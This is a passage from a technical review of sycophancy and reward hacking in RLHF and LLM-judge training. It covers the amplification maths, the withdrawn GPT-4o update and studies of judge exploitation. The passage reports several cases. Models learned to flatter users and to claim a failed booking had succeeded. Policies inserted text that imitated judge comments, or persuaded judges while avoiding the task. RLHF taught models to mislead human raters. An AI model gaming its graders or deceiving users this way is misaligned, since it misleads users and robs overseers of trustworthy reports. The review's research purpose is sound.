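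The researchers conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. That describes two of the datasets reasonably well, but in Chatbot Arena the largest difference they report is for mistaken moral claims. Whether the preference is weak also depends on how one counts ties. Among pairs whose answers differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. These figures are not adjusted for answer quality, so they cannot replace a matched test.

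Some of the preference may also be for warmth. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. The preferred answers offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

Replacing human raters with an LLM judge does not remove the bias. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's Gemma compared answers using Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

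Rubrics can introduce the bias as well. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained small Llama models on rubrics for 20 values and others on rubrics for the opposite values. The models trained on the original values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to cause trouble, and with 20 random values the effect went in both directions. Checking a rubric for lines that reward validation is still an easy precaution.

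### How a small preference grows in training

A preference of 55 to 45 sounds harmless, but training can widen it greatly, depending on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The policy that maximises reward minus this penalty gives each answer y the probability

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β),

where π₀(y) is its probability under the starting model, r(y) is its reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. The smaller β is, the further the policy can move.

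If agreeable answers win 55% of matched comparisons, their Bradley–Terry reward is higher by ln(55/45), or about 0.20. With β = 0.1, training multiplies their odds by

exp(0.20/0.1) = (55/45)^10 ≈ 7.4.

If the starting model agrees in 20% of its answers, the odds of agreement are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 7.4 gives odds of about 1.85, or agreement in about 65% of answers. The next table repeats the calculation for other values, always starting from 20%.

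| Matched comparisons won by the agreeable answer | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 17% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 52% | 21% | 36% | 55% |
| 55% | 23% | 65% | 93% |
| 60% | 27% | 94% | 99.9% |

The calculation assumes that the reward model has learned the gap exactly, that agreeable and other answers have the same spread of rewards apart from this gap, that training reaches the optimum, and that the answers are equally correct. When the user is wrong, a reward for truthfulness works against the reward for agreement and may outweigh it. Real training also often stops well short of the optimum. The 65% therefore illustrates how strong the effect can be but does not predict what a given model will do.

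Biases large enough to matter can be hard to detect. A team needs about 800 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of telling a true rate of 55% from 50%. It needs about 4,900 for a true rate of 52%, which would still raise the share from 20% to 36% at β = 0.1.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) covers the general case, in which rewards vary within each group of answers. (Its β is the inverse of the one used here, so a β of 10 in the paper is 0.1 here.) For a given prompt, training increases agreement exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher among the agreeing answers than among the correcting ones. The size of the change also depends on the share of answers that agreed before training. A model that almost never agrees with a false belief has few agreeing answers to reinforce, so multiplying the odds by 7.4 would raise a share of 0.1% to only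 about 0.7%.

When β is large and the policy stays close to its starting point, comparing the two groups' average rewards is enough. When β is small, a few answers with very high rewards can reverse the result. Suppose every correcting answer has a reward of 0, while 90% of agreeing answers have −0.1 and 10% have 0.5. The agreeing answers have a lower average reward, −0.04. With β = 1, their odds fall by about 2%. With β = 0.1, their odds rise about fifteenfold, because the policy concentrates on the few that score 0.5. Teams should therefore look at the highest-scoring agreeing answers as well as the average.

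The paper then traces the average gap back to the labels. Only pairs with one agreeing and one correcting answer can create the gap, which depends on the average log-odds that the agreeing answer wins. The agreeing answer can win most comparisons even when the average reward is higher for correction. For example, if it has a 60% chance of winning in nine pairs out of ten and a 1% chance in the tenth, it wins 54% of comparisons. But the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the reward is slightly higher for correction. This result assumes enough data for the reward model to reproduce the raters' preferences exactly.

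Shapira and colleagues tested the theory with factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed a correct one. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on about 30–40% of prompts, and the correcting answers did on the rest.

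The researchers then sampled several answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As they sampled more, agreement rose on the prompts where the reward favoured it and fell on the others. This is roughly what we would expect from selecting on that reward, though the researchers had measured the gap on another model's answers. A policy trained with RLHF also agreed with the user more often than it had before reinforcement learning.

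### How much comes from preference training

Other evidence suggests that most sycophancy is already there before preference training begins. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. The three benchmarks covered factual pushback, political and philosophical opinions, and personal advice. Once the models had learned to follow instructions from example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

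These results limit how much one can blame on preference labels, but they are compatible with the amplification formula, which predicts no increase where the labels are balanced and a decrease where they favour correcting the user. Percentage points understate changes near the top of a scale. On the opinion benchmark, preference training raised Tülu 3's agreement from 84.8% to 92.0%, which roughly doubled the odds of agreement. In all three model families, the chosen answers also had stronger internal signs of sycophancy than the rejected ones.

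The example answers may reflect earlier preference training, because frontier models wrote many of them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge they could not trace this influence. For OLMo 3, the largest increase in sycophancy on opinions came after preference training, in a final stage that rewarded checkable answers. A team that wants a less sycophantic model therefore has to check its example answers and later training stages as well as its preference labels.

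### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company finished the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account.

The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that users' memory settings can sometimes make sycophancy worse. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment separating the effects, so we can't tell from this case how much the thumbs-up reward contributed.

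Before release, the update's scores on OpenAI's evaluation datasets looked good, and a small group of users who tried it in an A/B test (a randomised comparison with the existing model) seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it launched the update because of the users' positive response.

The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because both relied on users' approval. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which could all rise if people enjoy being agreed with.

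OpenAI first changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, then restored the earlier version of the model. It added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that behaviour problems could now block a launch even when A/B results are good. It also planned to let users opt in to an early trial and to give hands-on testing more weight. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had promised to change its training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. The post also noted that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

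### Paid raters and users' thumbs-up ratings

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that labels favour agreement more when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, but they did not test this. A user who gives a thumbs-up is rating an answer to their own question, may hold the belief at issue and can skip the rating, whereas a paid rater usually judges someone else's conversation, follows written guidelines and has to rate whatever comes up. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises experiments in which users rated sycophantic answers as higher quality and were more willing to use them again.

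*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model to predict which answers would receive a heart, or "Love", reaction. Users gave one to about 0.1% of messages, often to end a conversation warmly. Adding this reward to the usual ones for helpfulness and safety raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7% at a low weight and 28% at a higher one. According to the paper's introduction, helpfulness and safety held up, but its results show that both scores fell, and that helpfulness fell more at the higher weight. When hearts were given too much weight, the chat model also learned to add closings such as "Bye! Sending Love!".

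*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), Meta's report on chatbots for its social apps, calls users' ratings unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. They also tended to give it to the final answer rather than to useful clarifying questions, which taught the reward model to favour long answers over questions. Meta kept the ratings as an extra score for choosing among sampled answers, where they influence the model less.

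Training on user approval can teach a model more harmful behavior than flattery. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) repeatedly trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In therapy-like chats, the models learned to encourage drug use or violence when users rewarded it. They also learned to say that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, because the user could not see the error.

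In a more realistic version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users and give them that encouragement, while behaving well with nearly everyone else. The amplification formula helps explain why so few users were enough. It applies to each prompt separately, so a bias confined to 2% of conversations can have its full effect there if the model can tell which conversations those are. The prompts in the main experiment made this easy by describing these users as gullible or dependent, but the researchers report similar results without that description.

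Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity largely missed the change. Adding existing safety data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when that data made up three quarters of the training set. It did improve the test scores, which made the model look safer than it was. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking instead.

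Language models played all the users, so the study provides no estimate of how common such ratings are among real people. It does show that a small group of users can matter and that average ratings can hide the problem. This risk is smaller with paid raters, because the model usually has no information about who will rate its answer and cannot adapt to that person. It can still learn to give answers that appeal to raters in general, including ones that mislead them about what is correct.

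### Correcting the labels or the reward

The most direct remedy is to fix the data before training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend measuring the preference for agreement separately by whether the user's claim is valid, how open the user seems to disagreement and what the claim is about. They then recommend reweighting the pairs in which the answer that corrects the user should be preferred. A team can also add mirrored prompts in which the user holds the opposite view but the better answer stays the same. The reward model is then trained on examples where the same answer is preferred whether or not it agrees with the user.

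Another option is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that keeps training from increasing agreement on a prompt. In this section's notation it is

λ = β · ln(M_agree / M_correct),

where each M is the average of exp(r/β) for that group of answers, and the penalty is zero if the formula gives a negative number. In the worked example, λ is 0.20, which cancels the reward gap and leaves the share of agreeable answers at 20%. The penalty prevents an increase but does not remove the sycophancy the model started with. The paper did not train a model with it. In practice, a team would also need to recognise false beliefs and detect agreement reliably, and the policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

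Changes to the reward model have had mixed results. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2's reward model selected less sycophantic answers when they added an explicit request for truthful answers to the conversation before scoring. *From Constitutions to Control* used a reward model with a visible weight for each behaviour, so developers could penalise sycophancy directly or prevent its weight from being positive. Stronger penalties reduced the effect of a user's stated opinion but did not eliminate it.

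*One Bias After Another* instead found a direction in each reward model's internal activity that separated agreement from disagreement, and removed it. On one set of questions, this cut the rate at which a reward model gave way to a user's wrong answer from 36.5% to 16.0%. On a mathematics test, the same rate rose from 75.6% to 88.7% for another reward model. A team that tries this should repeat the matched test afterwards on each type of question it plans to train on.

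## Training a model on a judge's verdicts

A preference for agreement is only one of many errors that a judge can pass on to a policy. A judge may also reward a confident tone or accept solutions that skip the hardest step. An error like this slightly lowers the judge's accuracy on a test set, but in training the policy is rewarded for answers that trigger the error and learns to write more of them.

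### How a rare error takes over

Suppose a policy answers 20% of hard questions correctly. On 79% it makes an ordinary mistake, and on the remaining 1% it skips the difficult step and confidently states a wrong result. The judge accepts 80% of the correct answers, 10% of the ordinary mistakes and 99% of the confident ones, so its verdicts are right 87% of the time. A judge that rejected every confident mistake but was otherwise identical would be right 88% of the time, so the two would score almost the same on a test set.

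The next table shows what the amplification formula from the previous section predicts when the reward is the judge's acceptance rate for each kind of answer. A smaller β lets the policy move further from its starting point.

| | Before training | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Correct answers | 20% | 49% | 80% | 75% | 31% |
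| Confident mistakes | 1% | 4% | 10% | 25% | 69% |
| Judge's accuracy on the policy's answers | 87% | 82% | 73% | 60% | 25% |

The policy improves at first because it makes fewer ordinary mistakes. But the judge accepts confident mistakes slightly more often than correct answers, so further training replaces correct answers with confident mistakes. The average reward rises throughout, so it doesn't reveal this change. The judge applies the same standards in every column, and its accuracy falls only because a growing share of the answers are the kind it judges badly.

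The example also depends on the policy already making confident mistakes that training can reinforce. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found that a judge's accuracy on a fixed test poorly predicts whether a policy will exploit the judge, because exploitation depends on the combination of judge and starting policy.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) measured the effect in real training runs. Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 policies on school mathematics problems, with a fixed judge's verdicts as the only reward. The judge received the problem and the policy's solution but not the correct answer. The Qwen2.5 7B judge accepted one solution that correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then added these up to 31 instead of 41.

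The following table shows results for the smaller policy with five of the judges. AUC is the chance that a judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one.

| Judge | AUC before training | False positive rate, before and late in training | Policy's accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 16% → 47% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 27% → 86% | 33% → 25% |
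| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28% → 76% | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 27% → 89% | 33% → 21% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% → 99% | 33% → 9% |

Tests on fixed data are somewhat useful for rejecting weak judges. Across all 12 combinations of policy and judge, a higher AUC was associated with less exploitation (rank correlation −0.69). But the three judges in the middle of the table looked similar before training, and the policy's accuracy later fell by anywhere from 3 to 12 points.

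As a control, Wang repeated the training but rewarded correct answers instead of a judge's verdicts. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, whereas no judge had produced a clear gain. The smaller policy did not clearly improve even in the control, so its flat accuracy under the Qwen2.5 7B judge may be due more to the short training run than to the judge. The short run does not explain the large falls under weaker judges, because the same policy still scored 32% at the end of the control.

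Training on a more accurate judge can produce a worse policy. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built judges from Qwen3 models by training a small classifier on each model's internal activity to predict whether a science answer met each item of a rubric. The judge with 8 billion parameters matched the reference labels better than the one with 1.7 billion (F1 scores of 0.864 and 0.835). But the policy trained on the larger judge improved from 0.232 to 0.506 on the final rubric score, while the one trained on the smaller judge reached 0.643.

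The researchers suggest that the larger judge gave many answers nearly the same extreme score, so the training algorithm had little basis for telling them apart. GPT-4o supplied both the reference labels and the final scores, so its preferences may have inflated the gains. In a blind comparison, members of the research team preferred the policy trained on the smaller judge to the untrained one in 72 of 100 cases. This is evidence that the training helped, but not evidence for the ranking of the two judges.

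*RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a similar limit for reward models. Scores on its benchmark strongly predicted how well a reward model picked the best of several answers. But RLHF results also depended on whether the reward model and the policy came from the same line of models, which a score for the reward model alone cannot capture.

### When a stronger judge approves

Reasoning judges usually do better than other judges on fixed tests. Liu and colleagues tested whether they are also safer to train on. Their standard throughout was a reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, which is an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. They used about 164,000 of its scores to train smaller Qwen3 judges. Some learned to output a score directly. Others learned to reason first, in most cases by reproducing the reference judge's reasoning.

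The researchers then trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters on the small judges' scores. At intervals, both the small judge and the reference judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

Most policies trained on a judge that did not reason eventually received the highest possible score from that judge, but the reference judge's scores rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it. A penalty for drifting from the starting model did not prevent it either. The next table compares six of the small judges. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect.

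| Qwen3 judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Reference judge's scores for the policies late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.897 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 0.851 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 0.860 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 0.859 | Rose |
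| 8B, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 0.893 | Rose |

Agreement on the test set hardly predicts the last column. The two 4B judges differ by less than one point in agreement, but the reference judge's scores for their policies moved in opposite directions. The judge with rubrics had the highest agreement, and its policies still exploited it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that other researchers had also seen early signs of models fooling rubric-based graders.

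The reference judge's scores for the policies trained with the last two judges rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps, then quickly. Despite this apparent success, the Llama 3.1 8B policy had learned to avoid the task and surround its response with text that persuaded judges to approve of it. Liu and colleagues found that it did this consistently in the 100 examples they inspected.

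This policy also won 89.6% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 was the judge. That put it ahead of Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just behind OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). It scored only 39.1% on hard prompts, and the two policies that started from Qwen models did not do as well on the benchmark. But another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, reached 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, again by manipulating the judge.

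The small reasoning judges had probably learned the reference judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so outputs that fooled them also fooled the reference judge. The other small judges had different weaknesses, and the reference judge could still mark down policies that exploited them. The scores alone suggested that reasoning judges prevent reward hacking. Liu and colleagues rewrote the reference judge's prompt several times, including rules aimed at this exact kind of reward hacking, but the judge still failed to detect it.

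A stronger judge's approval is therefore not independent evidence that a policy has improved. In this experiment, gpt-oss-120b supplied the training labels, and GPT-4.1 comes from the same company. A judge from another company would be a better check, though not a fully independent one, given the errors that Kohli's judges shared.

### Adding a critic

Another approach is to show the judge an argument against each answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind on difficult mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). The policy, a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote a solution as the solver, then argued as the critic that the solution was wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both texts and judged whether the final answer was correct. The judge stayed fixed during training, and the researchers used the correct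 answers only to measure progress.

The judge voted eight times on each solution. If it voted to accept six times, the solver's reward was 6/8 = 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The critic's reward therefore rose only when the solver's fell.

Without a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined while its reward kept rising. The solver had learned to insert text that imitated comments from the judge or the critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained such text by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's assessments became more superficial and shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

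With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. In a comparison run that used correct answers as the reward, it peaked at 77.3%. Debate thus recovered

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on correct answers.

That percentage is uncertain because there was only one run with correct answers, compared with three for the judge alone and four for debate. Debate would have recovered 57% of the gap if that run had peaked one point lower, and 37% if it had peaked one point higher. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%. They acknowledge that this is too high because they treated several solutions to the same problem as independent.

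The steadier accuracy matters more in practice than the extra two points. On a task without known answers, nobody can see when accuracy peaks, so a team that trains on the judge alone may continue well past the peak. Some of the stability could come from slower learning, though, because a policy that changes more slowly takes longer to find a judge's weaknesses. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only half of each training batch taught the policy to solve problems.

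A test with a weaker judge suggests that the arguments themselves help. This judge could not reason before giving a verdict and had to reply in under 50 words. Its verdicts worsened fastest without a critic and slowest when the solver could answer the critic's objections. With the standard judge, letting the solver answer the critic made no difference.

Several simpler remedies failed. The first showed the judge two solutions and rewarded the one it preferred, in the hope that comparison with a correct solution would expose an incorrect one. The policy learned to exploit this judge faster than one that assessed solutions separately, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness. Asking for solutions in short numbered steps also made the problem worse, and a critic that was not trained alongside the solver worked no better than having no critic.

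The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a length limit, its objections grew much longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long text. Accuracy collapsed in these runs, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton's blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which shares the paper's title. The team therefore penalised critiques above a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. This kept training stable, but a short critique may leave no room to explain a subtle mistake.

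Even within the word limit, the critic used bold type, capital letters and claims of catastrophic errors. Its standard instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward for attacking them, and late in training it rarely conceded. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some dishonesty from the critic, since a team would deploy only the solver. They worry more that the tricks, and the word limit needed to contain them, could keep real flaws from reaching the judge.

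Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) that had a different result. The solver's accuracy rose, but exploitation of the judge got worse as the critic learned to win with unfounded objections. The policy could already solve most of the problems in the easier dataset, and Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (words or pieces of words). Kenton and colleagues think this limit was meant to make the task harder. The difference in difficulty may partly explain the different results, as may the different models and rules.

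A solver can improve while its judge gets worse, because the solver needs only a higher average reward for right answers than for wrong ones. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, and later, under the critic's influence, only 30% and 10%. If half the answers are right, the judge's accuracy has fallen from 70% to 60%, but right answers still get a higher average reward. This works only as long as the critic's tricks do not erase the remaining difference.

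All these results come from mathematics. An essay or a piece of advice has no single right answer for the critic to point to, so the judge might find it harder to dismiss persuasive but empty objections.

### Judges related to the model they score

After training, a team needs a judge that does not share the training judge's preferences. This is hard to arrange because many models learn from other models' answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe how a student model picks up habits of style and format from the model that wrote its training data. A judge related to that model tends to favor those habits and scores the student too highly.

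The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge comparisons between the students. For a given student, let w_own be its win rate with the related judge and w_other its win rate with the other judge. The bias for that student is

(w_own − m) / m, where m = (w_own + w_other) / 2,

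and the preference leakage score is the average for the two students. If each judge picks its own student in 62% of comparisons and the other student in 38%, the score is (62 − 50) / 50 = 24%.

The following table gives the average scores for students of GPT-4o and Gemini on two benchmarks.

| How the data writer and the judge are related | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| They are the same model | 23.6% |
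| The writer learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| They belong to the same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| They come from the same company but different series | 2.8% |

The effect is not universal, since scores were close to zero when GPT-4o and Llama judged each other's students. The score measures only how far two judges disagree in favour of their own students, not which judge is right. On pairs with human labels, however, GPT-4 wrongly preferred related models 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly preferred other models.

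Leakage was much weaker when the students learned from a model's verdicts instead of its written answers. The leakage score fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when the researchers used direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They did not test reinforcement learning, which can push a policy much further towards a judge's preferences. Teams should take particular care when the same model, or a closely related one, both writes example answers and judges the result.

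Asking a judge whether it recognises its student is no safeguard, because the judges were right in only 30% to 53% of cases, about as often as guessing or worse. The students' answers did carry recognisable traces, since a small trained classifier could tell which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove differences in style reduced the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Correcting the scores with a separate set of examples reduced GPT-4's bias from 17.8 points to 7.3, while changing the prompt did not reduce it (18.3 points).

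### What to watch during training

Testing the policy on questions with known answers gives the clearest warning that it is exploiting the judge. A team can keep some of these questions out of training and regularly check how many the policy gets right and how many of its wrong answers the judge accepts. The judge's score on its original test set can't reveal exploitation, because those answers stay the same while the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) had the correct answers to all 25,600 samples in each run, and its average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. Exploitation is therefore not inevitable, at least in short runs.

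A judge's overall accuracy can stay fairly high even when it accepts most wrong answers. Suppose a policy gets 75 of 100 questions right. Early in training, the judge accepts 70 of the right answers and 5 of the wrong ones. Later it accepts 74 right answers and 20 wrong ones. Its accuracy falls only from 90% to 79%, but its false positive rate rises from 20% to 80%. Kenton and colleagues track the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one no better than chance. In this example it falls from 0.73 to 0.34.

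The question set has to be large enough for the policy to give many wrong answers. If the policy gets 75% of 500 questions right, only 125 answers are wrong, so a false positive rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way.

The policy's accuracy can also be misleading, depending on how the team samples its answers. In one of Wang's runs, accuracy rose by 23 points in the first 50 steps when answers were sampled randomly, but by only 3.5 points when the policy always gave its most likely answer, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The policy had mostly started giving the answers it already favoured more consistently. A team that tracks both figures can distinguish this from an improvement in what the policy can solve.

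On open-ended tasks, known answers are scarce, and mathematics questions can serve only as a rough check for whether a policy has learned to trick the judge. There is some reason to expect this check to work. Kenton and colleagues found that rewards learned from a judge carried over to new problems better than rewards learned from correct answers did. They suggest that a judge makes the same errors on many questions, so a policy that finds a trick can use it widely. But the policies that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users learned to behave badly only with certain users, so a trick may also be limited to prompts that the mathematics questions do not cover.

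For those tasks, a second judge can help. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a stronger judge from another model family regrade the policy's answers to an unfamiliar set of prompts every 20 training steps. The researchers record how far the training judge's scores exceed the second judge's and what share of rubric items only the training judge accepts. A growing gap is a reason to stop and inspect the answers. A small gap is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because the second judge also makes mistakes and the policy may have fooled both, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The second judge should not be a model that supplied the labels or example answers, and its scores should never enter the reward.

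A team can test these checks before relying on them by planting a known bias in the judge and doing a short training run to see whether its measurements change in time. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge to observe when a policy began to exploit them.

People also have to read the policy's answers. If a trick appears in 5% of them, reading 60 random answers gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, since 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95. For a trick that appears in 2%, the same chance requires about 150 answers. Readers should also look at the highest-scoring answers, where exploitation is likely to show up first, and compare them with answers from earlier in training. They need enough time to check the claims, because someone reading quickly may miss the same error the judge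 missed, such as one wrong sum in a fluent solution.

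## Testing whether RLHF makes models mislead human raters

A rater who overlooks an arithmetic error will approve the solution that contains it. A model trained on such ratings may therefore learn to exploit raters' blind spots, just as it can exploit an LLM judge's. Ratings would then keep improving while the remaining mistakes became harder to catch. Teams also check LLM judges against human labels, so a model that misleads raters would make that check less reliable too.

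### What would count as evidence

To establish that RLHF makes a model mislead raters, researchers have to show that approval rises by more than correctness and that raters accept a larger share of the wrong answers (a higher false positive rate). Higher approval alone isn't enough, because a model that gives more correct answers should get more approval.

The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters accept, can rise after training even if no answer has become more convincing. Suppose a model gets 25 easy and 25 hard questions wrong before training, and raters accept 20% of its wrong answers to the easy questions and 60% of those to the hard ones. Their false positive rate is 40%. If training corrects all the easy mistakes, only the hard ones remain and the rate rises to 60%. A fair test therefore compares the rates before and after training using only questions that the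 model gets wrong both times.

A positive result would show that training had a misleading effect, but not that the model intends to deceive. A model can learn to guess an answer and defend it well without tracking whether it is true. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) describes this as indifference to truth, which can show up as vague wording, unverified claims or misleading selections of true facts. To deceive in the usual sense, the model would need to have the right answer available and give another one because raters will accept it. Researchers cannot establish this from ratings alone and also need evidence of what the model could have answered.

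### Reading and programming against the clock

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes models mislead human raters, using about 150 hours of the raters' work. They trained small models with RLHF on two tasks and compared each model before and after training.

The reading task used QuALITY, a dataset of questions on passages averaging about 5,000 tokens. For each question, the researchers kept the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model chose between them and wrote an argument for its choice. Raters saw the passage, the question, both options and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was right. Reading the passage at a normal speed would take about 15 minutes, so raters could only skim it or look for the parts mentioned in the argument. The 35 raters were native English speakers,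 most of them teachers, writers, editors or students.

In the programming task, the model wrote Python solutions to problems from APPS, a benchmark with an average of 34 tests per problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to assess each program, and they could write and run their own tests.

The team used three rewards:

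- For reading, the *task-specific* reward model learned from people's assessments of answers and arguments in an earlier study, which had no time limit.
- The *general* reward model, also for reading, learned from users' choices on Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two models.
- For programming, a solution earned 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for the problem and 0 if it did not.

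The programming reward imitated how raters checked programs. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward's correlation with raters' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between different raters' verdicts (0.63).

The raters did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training, and none of them saw the same question twice. They earned more for correct verdicts. They used steps of 25% to rate their confidence that an answer was right, and anything above 50% counted as approval. The researchers measured the false positive rate only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. The table shows the results, and its last two columns are calculated from the published figures, assuming that correctness stayed the same.

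| Setting | Rise in approval | Raters' verdicts that were wrong | False positive rate | Change in wrong answers approved, per 100 answers | Change in right answers approved, per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | +11 | −5 |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | +8 | +1 |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | +14 | 0 |

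To get the last two columns, let W be the share of all answers that are wrong and approved, R the share that are right and approved, and c the share that are right. Then

approval = W + R and rater error = W + (c − R),

and the two add up to 2W + c. If c does not change, W rises by half the combined rise in approval and error. In programming this is (14.3 + 14.4) / 2, or about 14 points, so practically all of the extra approval went to wrong programs. Correctness barely rose in the experiment, and each point of improvement would lower the increase in W by only half a point.

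With the task-specific reward, raters were wrong more than half the time. They approved more wrong answers and fewer right ones, so the trained model's arguments did more than make raters generally lenient.

Only about 100 of the 250 questions in each setting were answered wrongly by both versions, so the increases in the false positive rate have a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way. The increases are still too large to dismiss as chance. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the raters in the two reading settings and for nine of the ten programmers. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless.

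Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the original rewards. This suggests that the original rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### How the wrong answers persuaded raters

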